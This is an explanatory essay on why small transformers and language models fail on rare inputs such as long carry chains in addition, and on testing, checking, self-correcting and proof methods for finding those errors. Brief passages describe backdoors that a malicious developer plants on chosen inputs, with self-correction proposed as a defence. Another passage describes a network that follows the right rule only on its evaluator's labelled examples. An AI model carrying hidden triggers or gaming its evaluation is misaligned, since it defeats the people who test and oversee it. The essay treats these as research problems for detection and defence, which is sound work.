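A five-digit network that always lost full-length carries would have failed about 45 times in a million, so the zero in the first row rules that out. The network could still fail on some of them. With no errors in a million, the 95% interval for the failure rate extends to 3.7 per million, and if all those failures were on full-length carries, the network could be getting 8% of them wrong. Testing it on every pair of five-digit numbers with such a carry would take little compute, since there are only 450,000.

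Zero errors on a million random ten-digit sums is almost no evidence that a network handles full-length carries. A sample of that size contains about 22 carry chains of six or more columns and about two of seven or more. A network that looked back only seven columns would get a perfect score on this test about 87% of the time.

The training loss is better evidence here than the test, because the training data was enriched with long carries. If full-length carries had come up regularly in the final batches and the ten-digit network had got them wrong, its loss could not have been near 7 × 10^-9. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the enriched data contained full-length carries, rather than carries of five or six columns.

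The 14-digit network is the exception. Its 199 failures don't match a rule that looks back either four or five columns, which would fail on about 450 or 40 sums per million of that length, respectively. The 15-digit network, which trained for a third longer, failed only 10 times, so the length of the numbers doesn't by itself explain the 14-digit network's failures.

### The same recipe on subtraction

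Subtraction has an equivalent of the long carry. In 100,000 − 1, a borrow has to pass through every column. Quirke and colleagues enriched the training data with such cases too, but the results were much less consistent. Two eight-digit subtraction networks differed only in their random seeds, yet one failed on 1 question per million and the other on 487. For two six-digit networks, the figures were 2 and 3,889.

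Knowing the rare class and training on it did not reliably remove the errors, even on a task about as simple as addition. The unlucky eight-digit network had a loss of only 0.000025.

They also reused the adders by copying a trained addition network into a larger one and training the result on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Ten of the twelve networks built this way failed on six or fewer additions per million. The other two, an eight-digit network and an 11-digit one, failed on 50 and 11,066 per million. Their final losses were nearly the same, 0.000043 and 0.000059, so the loss gave almost no indication that one failed about 200 times as often as the other. An 11-digit network trained on addition alone failed on 2 per million.

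Periodically restoring the copied components to their original values during training made accuracy worse. In one network that Quirke and colleagues examined, most of these components still performed their original function but had also become part of how the network subtracts.

### Number formats and position labels

Changing how a sum is written can make long carries easier without adding more examples of them. Before 2025, most work on arithmetic in transformers focused on such changes. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that simple format changes raised accuracy considerably, and that accuracy jumped once there was enough training data.

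The simplest change is to write the units digit first, and a more extensive one is to write out the intermediate steps. If the network writes down each column's carry, every step takes two digits and an incoming carry and returns a digit and an outgoing carry. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps, and even a long carry uses no others. On random sums, each makes up about half a percent of all steps, so a modest training set contains thousands of examples of every one.

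With both formats, the network still has to find the right digits, which gets harder as the numbers get longer. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) gave each digit a label for its position within its number to help with this. Networks trained this way on 20-digit numbers got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right.

That is a large improvement in handling length, but it is weak evidence that the network handles long carries correctly. A network that looked back only four columns would get 99.6% of random 100-digit sums right.

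MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer* grades a small transformer by the longest carry chain in each sum, which is much more informative than an overall score. The network first learns single carries, then chains of two, and so on up to the longest chain that its training numbers allow. This supports the view that errors on long carries are a stage in training, at least for short numbers. But when the network masters carrying depends heavily on the random seed, and some runs don't master it within the allowed steps. Someone who stopped training when the average loss looked good could easily stop after the network had learned one chain length but before it had learned the next.

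### Size is not the obstacle

Addition needs very few parameters. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It began when he gave the same request to two coding agents, and Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. *57 Parameters Is All You Need* (Zarechnev, 2026) presents a trained network with only 57 and describes its addition as perfect.

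An entry in the challenge needs only 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out sums. If these are random, a network that works out each carry from only the previous three columns would pass with about 99.7%, and one that uses five would have about an 80% chance of making no mistakes. So the size record doesn't by itself show that such small networks handle every carry, but it does show that size isn't the reason a model with billions of parameters fails at addition.

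Large language models, by contrast, learn addition as a by-product of training on text of every kind. Sums of 50-digit numbers make up a minute share of that text, so long addition is itself a rare class of input. A model could get every such sum wrong without any visible effect on its average loss over text.

Bie and colleagues tested the leading models of 2025 on addition. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers, or 10,000 sums per model. They graded generously, counting the number closest to the correct sum when a reply contained several.

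Every model without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made noticeable errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three than at the lengths in between, so longer numbers were not always harder.

The likely reason is how the model receives its input. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and GPT-5 gets digits in groups of three, counted from the left, so the last group may have only one or two. Misalignment errors reflect this grouping. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also seem to read digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read single digits, usually shifted it by one. The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping is not purely a disadvantage.

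The mix of errors differed a lot between models. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. Together, the two types accounted for 77.5% of GPT-4o's errors, 60.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 55.6% of Gemma 3 27B's. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

### Why a lower error rate is not enough

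If errors are independent, Bie and colleagues' formula gives the chance of a correct sum as (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of an error at each close carry and n is the number of close carries. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 100-digit sum has around 19, and p has to be about 0.05% for the model to get 99% of those sums right. Cutting p tenfold lets the model add numbers about ten times as long with the same accuracy, but unless p is zero, the model will get most sums wrong once the numbers are long enough.

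The formula doesn't explain where p comes from. Baeumel and colleagues found that some older models look only one column ahead and guess when that column's digits sum to 9, which could explain part of p. But only about half of all close carries are in columns whose digits sum to 9. In the other half, the digits sum to 8 and a carry comes in, or they sum to 10 and no carry comes in. Looking one column ahead is enough to get all of those right.

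Counting errors separately for the two halves would therefore help distinguish the causes. If nearly all close-carry errors came from columns whose digits sum to 9, limited look-ahead would be the better explanation, and the errors would be systematic in the sense that they belong to a known class. If the errors were spread over both halves, the model would be making noisy mistakes near a boundary.

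On present evidence, both main types of error are best described as sporadic with a known risk factor. For one type, the risk factor is a close carry. For the other, in some models, it is a length not divisible by three. These errors are easy to find with a few hundred random long sums, unlike the six-column rule's failures.

### Reasoning and code execution

The formats that helped small transformers now appear in language models' output without anyone imposing them. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and when it adds numbers, those steps can look like school arithmetic.

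Willison (2026) measured the effect in autumn 2026 on Qwen3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model he ran on his own machine. The model had to add two numbers of up to 13 digits and give the answer in words. With reasoning switched off, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right, or 24%, and none of the 270 in which both numbers had 11 or more digits. With reasoning switched on, it got 167 of 169 right. In its written reasoning, it lined up the digits and added the columns from right to left, noting each carry.

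The comparison is imperfect because Willison ran a compressed version of the model, and asking for words adds a second task to the addition. With only 169 sums, the true error rate with reasoning could be from about 0.1% to 4%. The two failures were not at the longest lengths: one sum added a 2-digit number to an 8-digit one, and the other added a 12-digit number to a 9-digit one. Willison expects a second run to fail on different sums. Still, the rise from 24% to 99% within the same model is far too large for these limitations to explain.

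He also reproduces an older run of the same test on GPT-4o. When both numbers had 3, 6 or 9 digits, GPT-4o got 97% right. It got 23% right at 7 digits, 13% at 8, none at 10 or 11, and 63% at 12. The cause is probably again the grouping of digits in threes. GPT-4o receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, but the English name of the number splits it into 1, 234 and 567. The two groupings agree only when the length is a multiple of three. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this systematic weakness, which affects two thirds of all lengths.

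A model can also use a program to compute the sum. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that can run code, and it was the only model whose accuracy did not drop substantially with length. It usually wrote a short Python script. It still made some errors when it answered without running code or copied the script's result incorrectly.

Having the model run Python code solves the problem for addition itself, since Python carries correctly at any length. The remaining errors are in steps the model still has to learn, such as deciding to run the code and copying its output. Copying has an exact definition, so developers can test it or replace it with ordinary software that passes the result through. The decision to run the code is harder to check, because the model might skip it for some unusual wording of a question. Nobody has a list of such wordings to test, and the rules of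 arithmetic can't be used to produce one.

### Adding cases that nobody has listed

The main objection to enriched training is still that a trainer has to know which class of inputs to add, and long carries are unusually easy to identify. Bie and colleagues doubt that fixing individual weaknesses as people discover them is a workable way to make general-purpose systems reliable.

One reply is that some fields allow a complete list of edge cases. Quirke and colleagues call a network "known-good" if somebody has understood its algorithm, identified and tested every edge case, and measured at most one error in a million. They suggest that logical reasoning and planning could meet this standard too. This is plausible for logical operations such as AND and OR, but much less so for planning, for which they list no edge cases. The subtraction results also count against this reply, because the trainers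 had the right list and some networks still failed thousands of times per million.

A trainer may not need to know the exact class, however. Someone who knows that addition works in columns, but not that 9 is special, could pick one of the 19 possible column totals at random for each training sum and force half of the columns to have it. That total would be 9 in one sum in 19. Carries through all ten columns of a ten-digit sum would then occur about once in 18,000 sums instead of once in two billion. The trainer still has to guess which features of the input to vary, and more examples may not remove every error. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers on many rare flip-flop strings, most of the networks kept making some errors.

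I think the written steps provide the better reply. A network that works column by column doesn't need examples of long carries, because a long carry is made of the same 200 steps as a short one. Somebody normally has to know the algorithm to supply those steps, so the original objection seems to apply again. But Qwen3.8 had evidently learned the school method during its training, without a trainer building a course on long carries for Willison's test. Where people have written down a procedure often enough for a model to learn it, the rare inputs may not need separate attention. That still leaves tasks whose procedure no one has written down, and the slips a model makes while following a procedure it knows.

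## Finding wrong inputs by testing, without the true algorithm

If training can't be relied on to remove every error, evaluators have to look for the ones that remain. This is easy for addition, because any calculator supplies the correct answers, but for many other tasks nobody has a procedure that is right on every input. Evaluators then have to choose inputs on which the network might fail and recognize wrong answers without having the correct ones to compare against. Most methods help with only one of these problems. Addition is still a good task for testing these methods, because we can work out exactly what each would miss.

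### Relations between answers

Someone who can't add may still know that swapping the two numbers in a sum doesn't change the answer, and that raising one of them by 1 raises the answer by 1. These are *consistency relations*, equations that correct outputs must satisfy and that anyone can check without knowing the correct outputs. In *metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues named in 1998, a software tester runs a program on one input, changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, and runs the program again. If the two answers violate the relation, at least one of them is wrong.

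Two answers may be consistent with each other and still both be wrong. The table shows how the six-column rule does on five relations, where A(x, y) is the rule's answer for x + y.

| Relation | Six-column rule on random 20-digit sums |
|---|---|
| A(x, y) = A(y, x) | Always satisfied |
| A(x, 0) = x | Always satisfied |
| A(10x, 10y) = 10 × A(x, y) | Always satisfied |
| A(x, y + 1) = A(x, y) + 1 | Violated about once in five million sums |
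| A(x, y) = A(x + u, y − u), for a random u | Violated a few times in a million sums |

The rule uses only the total of each column, so swapping the numbers makes no difference. Adding 0 never produces a carry, and multiplying both numbers by 10 moves every column one place to the left. A tester could therefore check the first three relations on every pair of numbers and never find the error. The last two can reveal it, but on random sums they do so about as often as the error occurs, or less often. Relations let a tester check outputs without knowing the correct answers, but the tester usually still has to search for inputs that reveal the error.

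Subtracting each digit of a seven-digit number x from 9 gives a second number, c. Every column of x + c sums to 9, so the answer is 9,999,999, and the six-column rule gets it right. Raising c by 1 should raise the answer by 1, to 10,000,000, but for nine in ten values of x the rule gives 0. A tester who happened to combine these two familiar facts would find the error almost at once, without having thought about carries.

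An equally useful relation for the flip-flop task is that inserting another "ignore" before the final "read" should never change the answer. A tester can insert fifty of them to create the long gaps that random strings almost never contain, without needing a theory of why long gaps might be hard.

### Checking answers as they are used

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checking*, which tests a program's answers while the program is in use. A checker examines the answer to each input, and may run the program on other inputs to do so. It almost always approves the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost always rejects the answer if it is wrong. Nobody has to find the rare inputs in advance, because the checker tests each answer when a user requests it.

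An old bookkeeper's trick, *casting out nines*, is a partial checker for addition. Every whole number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits when divided by 9. The digits of 3,482,917 sum to 34, which leaves 7, and those of 6,517,083 sum to 30, which leaves 3. These remainders add up to 10, which leaves 1, so the correct answer must also leave 1. The six-column rule answers 0, which leaves 0, so the user knows that the answer is wrong.

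A partial checker can miss a whole class of common errors. A single close-carry error, of the kind Bie and colleagues found in language models, changes the answer by a power of ten. Powers of ten leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so casting out nines catches every such error. The models' other common mistake was to shift one number sideways before adding. Shifting a number to the left doesn't change the sum of its digits, so casting out nines misses all of these errors. The corresponding check with 11, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits, catches single close-carry errors too. It also catches a shift by one or three places unless the shifted number is a multiple of 11.

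### Correcting answers without finding the errors

Starting in 1990, Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a method that works for some functions. It uses a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on any input, with very high probability. The method, which they called *self-correcting*, does not locate the inputs on which the program fails.

Multiplication modulo N, which keeps only the remainder after division by N, shows how it works. To multiply x by y, the corrector picks two random numbers r and s below N and uses the identity

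xy = (x − r)(y − s) + (x − r)s + r(y − s) + rs

with all the arithmetic done modulo N. It asks the program for the four products on the right and adds them up. For example, let N = 100, x = 7 and y = 8, and suppose the random numbers are r = 45 and s = 63. Then x − r is 62 and y − s is 45. The four products are 62 × 45, 62 × 63, 45 × 45 and 45 × 63, which leave remainders of 90, 6, 25 and 35. These add up to 156, so the answer is 56. The program might get 7 × 8 wrong every time, but nobody has asked it for 7 × 8.

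Each of the four products, taken by itself, has two uniformly random factors. If the program is wrong on 1% of random pairs, each call fails with probability 1%, so the whole calculation fails at most 4% of the time. The corrector then repeats it with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer. With 15 tries, that answer can be wrong only if at least eight tries fail, which happens about once in 30 million times.

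That bound is the same for every x and y, however rare the input and whether or not the program's errors follow a pattern, because the corrector runs the program only on random inputs. For tasks with this structure, a low average error is therefore enough for the corrector to get the right answer even on the worst input, which a low average error can't guarantee without the corrector.

The multiplication network that failed on the zero-padded 2 × 2 is a good candidate for the corrector, because it was wrong on fewer than 1% of random pairs. With N = 10^100, the corrector would replace the padded 2 × 2 with four products of random 100-digit numbers and keep the last 100 digits of each product. By the same calculation, 15 tries would almost certainly give 4.

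### Testing whether the error rate is low enough

The corrector depends on the program being right on most inputs, so an evaluator without an answer key needs to confirm that too. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains the two relations that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used to test a program P for modular multiplication. The linear test checks that P(x₁, y) + P(x₂, y) = P(x₁ + x₂, y) for random inputs. The neighbour test checks that P(z + 1, y) = P(z, y) + y.

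Neither test is enough alone. A program that always answers 0 passes the linear test but fails the neighbour test, while one whose answers are always 5 too high passes only the neighbour test. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program that usually passes both tests must be right on most inputs.

In Warmbrand's version, the tester almost always passes a program with an error rate of at most 1 in 864 and almost always fails one with an error rate of 1 in 16 or more. It needs about 9,600 linear tests and 265 neighbour tests to misjudge either kind of program at most once in a thousand times. An error rate of 1 in 16 is low enough for the corrector, because at least one of its four calls is then wrong at most a quarter of the time.

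This self-test uses random inputs, so it is as likely to miss rare classes as any other random test. It only has to establish that the average error is low, because the corrector handles the inputs on which the algorithm is still wrong.

### Where self-correction breaks down

The corrector for multiplication has to add and subtract reliably. That requirement is reasonable because multiplication is harder than addition and subtraction, but an evaluator who can already add reliably doesn't need a network that adds.

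One way to avoid this is to have the network do the corrector's additions too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for addition modulo n. The corrector picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then uses it again to add the two results. If the program is wrong on 15% of inputs, the chance that any of the three calls is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote still works.

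But the example assumes that the 15% are scattered at random. Whatever u is, the last call adds two numbers with the same total as x and y, so trying new values of u does not correct a systematic error that depends on the total. The six-column rule usually answers 0 when the total is 10,000,000, so a corrector that kept splitting ten million in new ways would get mostly 0s and return 0 by majority vote. The corrector for multiplication avoids this problem because each of its calls uses a uniformly random pair.

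Parity has an even simpler sound corrector. To find the parity of a string x, it draws a uniformly random string r and runs the program on r and on x ⊕ r, which is x with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. The parity of x is odd if exactly one of these two strings has odd parity. Each string is uniformly random on its own, so *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) can bound the corrector's error by a constant times the program's average error. This average must be over uniformly random strings. A low loss on strings in which one bit is almost always 0 gives no such protection, because that bit is 1 in r half the time.

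MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*, a set of lecture notes, limits self-correction to "certain classes" of functions. Polynomials are one such class. In arithmetic modulo a prime larger than d + 1, a corrector can recover a polynomial of degree d from its values at d + 1 random points. Higher degrees need more calls to the program, and every call has to return the right value, so the program's average error must be lower. For a polynomial of degree 10, which needs 11 calls, the average error must be under about 4.5% for a majority vote to be safe.

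Errors in comparing two numbers are harder to correct. Shifting both numbers by the same random amount preserves their difference, so a tie stays a tie, and a network that gets all ties wrong is still wrong. Nobody knows how to replace a question in ordinary language with random questions whose answers combine into the one we want.

For more than forty years, experts had to derive these relations by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) introduced Bitween, a system that looks for them automatically. It runs a program on related random inputs, fits equations to the outputs by regression, and then verifies the equations. Bitween needed only 15 random samples to find the first known relation of this kind for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. A version in which a language model proposes the related inputs found relations for 64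 of 80 mathematical functions. This is an advance for functions with a formula, but all 80 were known scientific and machine-learning functions, so the result is little evidence about tasks that nobody can write as a formula.

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-correction as a defence against *backdoors*, errors that a malicious developer plants on chosen inputs. Cryptographic methods can make some backdoors impossible to detect, but a corrector doesn't need to detect them. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast self-correction with *randomized smoothing*, which runs the network on slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the network's answers on the whole neighbourhood of an input. Smoothing can also fail without an attacker if the network is wrong on a rare class of inputs, because the altered copies may belong to the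 same class. For example, if a sum has a carry that crosses 15 columns, changing a digit outside those columns leaves the carry in place.

A network can also satisfy every relation while computing the wrong function. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) considers a network that follows the right parity rule on the evaluator's labelled examples, which it may have seen in training, and a different parity rule on everything else. It scores perfectly on the examples and passes almost every linearity test, yet it is wrong on about half of all strings. Talwar detects the error by running the self-corrector on the labelled examples. The corrector computes each answer from the network's outputs on other, random inputs, so its answers follow the wrong rule, which doesn't fit the labels.

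Learning a parity rule on d bits takes at least about d labelled examples, but the evaluator never has to learn the rule. If some of the labels are wrong, learning it may be computationally infeasible while evaluation stays easy. The evaluator only estimates the network's average score, so this method detects a network that has memorized its test but not one that fails on a rare class.

### Comparing independently trained models

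An evaluator who knows no useful relation can train several networks and look for inputs on which they disagree. At least one network must be wrong on each such input. This method needs no answer key, so it is easy to run on millions of inputs.

Comparing networks trained with different seeds finds errors only if the networks fail on different inputs. For Neural GPUs, it would reveal the errors on zero-padded products, but not the errors on long carries that all the multiplication networks shared. It would sometimes help with the decimal adders, because about 5.5% of them could carry much further than the rest. On a sum with a 20-column carry, a group of ten adders would include at least one of these better adders about 43% of the time, and a group of fifty would about 94% of the time. The better adders would usually be outnumbered, so a majority vote would reject the correct answer.

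Software engineers faced the same problem much earlier. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed using it to test programs without an answer key, by treating an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

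Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a program that had been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases.

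But on some inputs as many as eight versions failed together. If versions with such low error rates had failed independently, fewer than one in a billion experiments of this size would have produced such a coincidence. Knight and Leveson had suspected that the failures wouldn't be independent, because people working separately tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult and mishandle the same boundary cases. They also pointed out that earlier experiments had treated agreement between versions as correctness, so they couldn't have detected shared errors.

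Cost used to be the other objection, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models now write programs so cheaply.

The models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not be better at checking each other.

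In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is easier to interpret because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

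Voting did badly there, but disagreement among the models would have been a useful warning. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, while the vote was wrong on 15.7%, so in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had chosen the right answer. However, the models will also disagree on many questions that the vote gets right, and some of the lone correct answers were probably lucky guesses. These questions tested knowledge, and models may share fewer wrong answers on an exact task such as addition, because there are so many ways to get a long sum wrong.

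### Extracting a small machine from the network

An evaluator can also compare a network with a simple description of it, such as a finite automaton, instead of with other networks. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states according to a table, and accepts or rejects the string depending on its final state. An automaton with two states can compute parity.

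*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses Angluin's algorithm for exact learning, with the trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are simple to answer by running the network on a string. Equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a whole automaton, are difficult to answer.

To answer them, Weiss and colleagues built a second rough model of the network. They divided the possible values of the network's internal state, or running memory, into regions and treated each region as one state of an automaton. A search then runs through this model and the learner's automaton together, starting with short strings. When the two disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the learner's automaton is wrong, the string goes back to the learner as a counterexample. If the rough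 model is wrong, the search splits one of its regions in two and starts again.

For seven standard test languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. It also found errors in networks that had looked correct. One LSTM, trained to recognize simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within a few seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample other than the one Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start.

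Random sampling had little chance of finding the wrong inputs, because with 38 possible characters, a random six-character string ends in ".net" about once in two million tries. The test set didn't help much either, because its invalid strings were valid addresses with a few random changes.

The method did similarly well on networks that check whether brackets match. One network had perfect accuracy on about 44,600 training strings. Each counterexample let the learner handle one more level of nesting, up to eight, while random sampling reached only two. One counterexample was a string with unmatched brackets that the network accepted.

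The evaluator can run this search without the true algorithm because the search compares the network only with descriptions of the network. Someone still has to recognize that "25.net" isn't an email address, but this is much less work than writing a rule for all addresses, and the strings are short enough to judge at a glance.

In principle, extracting an automaton from a recurrent network that adds from right to left would expose a short carry rule. True addition needs two states, carry and no carry. The six-column rule needs seven because it has to track how many columns the carry has crossed, so an extracted automaton with seven states would be an obvious warning.

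The method has serious limits. Agreement between the learner and the rough model doesn't prove that they match the network. A network with complicated behaviour may not correspond to any small automaton. For the email network, the learner reached 134 states before time ran out, and its automaton did little better than chance on the training strings. The search also needs access to a running internal state, which recurrent networks have and ordinary transformers don't.

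### Searching where errors are likely

An evaluator can often find more errors by trying very regular inputs than by sampling at random. For example, 90 20-digit numbers repeat one non-zero digit in every place except the last, which can be any digit, as in 44,444,444,444,444,444,447. Pairing these numbers gives 8,100 possible sums. The six-column rule fails on 360 of them, or 4.4%, compared with about six in a million random sums. Choosing these inputs doesn't require knowing about carries or giving 9 special treatment. The 4.4% rate doesn't predict how often users will meet the error, and estimating that requires a correction such as importance sampling.

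A tester can also choose the answer first and build an input that produces it, so the answer is known without multiplying. Price and colleagues tested multiplication networks on pairs of numbers whose product is a power of the base, or one less than such a power. In decimal, for instance, 2^100 × 5^100 is 10^100. A network that was reliable on random products failed much more often on these pairs.

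Another approach changes an input step by step, keeping the changes that make the network look worse. Without correct answers, "worse" has to mean something like a larger violation of a relation or more disagreement between two networks. If the searcher can see the parameters, the gradient shows which change to the input would most affect this measure. The search works when the measure gets worse gradually as the input gets closer to one the network gets wrong. With the six-column rule, the network is as correct on a sum with five of the six necessary 9s as on a sum with none, so the search gets no guidance until all six are present. A real network might become less confident as the carry gets longer, and the search could then use the drop in confidence as a guide.

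Counterexamples can also guide a search. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 30 tasks that involved writing *regular expressions*, short formulas that describe which strings to accept. Each task had 24 hidden test strings, and after each failed attempt the model received up to four of the strings it had got wrong. It passed all the tests for five tasks on the first attempt, and for all 30 within six attempts.

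Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then tested each solution on up to 320 new strings per round, built from words in the task, pieces of the formulas and small changes to earlier examples. When a solution failed, the model could try to repair it, up to twice. The probing produced 80 counterexamples, with at most four per round and two rounds per task, so at least ten solutions that had passed every hidden test were wrong. Seven of the 30 solutions still had errors at the end.

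The errors were mostly at boundaries. Some formulas accepted an empty string, or allowed extra characters around a word that should have stood alone.

This is good evidence that passing the tests meant little here, but the tests were weak. A program that passes 24 random tests could still fail on up to about 12% of similar inputs, so the errors weren't necessarily rare. The model had also seen some of the hidden strings as feedback, and each repair was aimed at them. The probing used the correct regular expression to recognize wrong answers, which an evaluator without the true algorithm can't do. Such an evaluator could still choose strings the same way, and use a consistency relation or disagreement between several solutions to decide which ones to look at.

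### What each method requires

The table runs roughly from the methods that require the least knowledge of the task to those that require the most.

| Method | What the evaluator must know | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | How to generate valid inputs | Inputs on which the models disagree | Errors that all the models share |
| Automaton extraction | The network's internal state, two labelled strings, and how to judge a few short ones | Short strings that depart from a simple rule | Errors in networks with no running state or no small automaton |
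| Metamorphic testing | An equation that correct answers satisfy | Violations on the inputs tried | Wrong rules that satisfy the equation, and rare inputs that nobody tries |
| Regular inputs built from their answers | How to construct inputs with known answers | Errors on highly regular inputs | Errors on irregular inputs |
| Program checking | A test that can reject a wrong answer during use | Wrong answers as users meet them | With a partial check, wrong answers that pass it |
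| Self-correction | How to rebuild an answer from random inputs, and that the average error on those is low | Nothing, but it corrects rare errors anyway | Errors on tasks with no such structure |
| Counterexample search with an answer key | The correct answer to any input | Errors close to known examples and boundaries | Errors far from anything the search tries |

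## Finding wrong inputs by examining the network

Another way to find errors is to work out from a network's parameters how it computes its answers, then deduce which inputs it will get wrong. ARC's position that nobody can make claims about untested inputs without such an explanation is too strong if taken literally. The self-corrector for multiplication gives right answers on rare inputs although nobody knows how the network multiplies, and an evaluator can always run a network on every member of a small class. But the self-corrector only works for tasks with special structure, and exhaustive testing requires someone to identify the class first. ARC's position is much more plausible for the many tasks where neither method is possible.

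The best test of an explanation of a network is whether researchers can use it to predict correctly where the network fails before they run those inputs. Quirke and Barez made such a prediction when they deduced, from the columns the one-layer adder reads, that it would fail on longer cascades. An explanation proposed after the failures are known is less convincing, because several explanations usually fit them.

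### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

A partial account of how a network works may still be useful. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules give perfect scores on ordinary inputs but disagree on other kinds. They successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on the other kinds, using only its attention patterns on ordinary inputs.

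The explanation for these predictions was weaker than the predictions themselves. When Li and colleagues disabled parts of the networks, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. The pattern was therefore more like a symptom than a cause, and a pattern that predicts reliably in one family of networks may mislead in another. Li and colleagues also knew in advance which rules were possible, which an evaluator often doesn't.

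*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) finds the internal features that produce a language model's answers on ordinary inputs, then checks whether the same mechanism produces its answer on a new input. Across five tasks, these features predicted correctness better than features with no causal role, especially on unfamiliar kinds of input. But the evaluator must already have the input, so the method might flag a sum with a long carry but wouldn't lead anyone to try one.

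### Turning weights into a guarantee

Gross and colleagues wanted to guarantee a network's accuracy, and chose a task small enough to compare the guarantee with the true accuracy. Their networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part. They trained 151 of these networks with different seeds, and the average accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) inputs was 99.92%.

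The weights make the attention a number receives grow by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Given 12, 50, 31, 20, it attends almost entirely to the 50 and outputs 50.

Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but a shorter proof can use the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To certify the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20, the prover checks simpler sequences that keep the 50 and the final 20 and contain at most one other value, such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. A mixture of 12 and 31 can't shift the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone, so if the network gets all the simpler sequences right, it must also get the original right.

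Proofs that are shorter still avoid checking every combination of three values. They rely on more detailed claims about the network, for example that the attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the sequence.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Simpler sequences | 2^25 | 95.31% |
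| No combinations of three values | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loses another 25 points.

The guarantee shrinks because the prover must assume the worst about anything left unexplained. Researchers who test an explanation usually replace the unexplained parts of the network with zeros or average values and check whether accuracy drops. When Gross and colleagues did this to one small component of the attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. But this average, too, would hardly change if the component mattered only for a rare class of inputs. A proof has to cover those inputs, so the prover counts an input as correct only if the network would get it right whatever value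 the unexplained part took.

The last two rows of the table show that a low guarantee can come from the proof rather than the network. Both proofs add two quantities that depend on the same input number. The cruder proof takes the worst case of each quantity separately, but these worst cases may require that number to have two different values at once. The better proof first moves most of the shared dependence into one of the quantities, which doubles the guarantee for the same network with almost no extra work.

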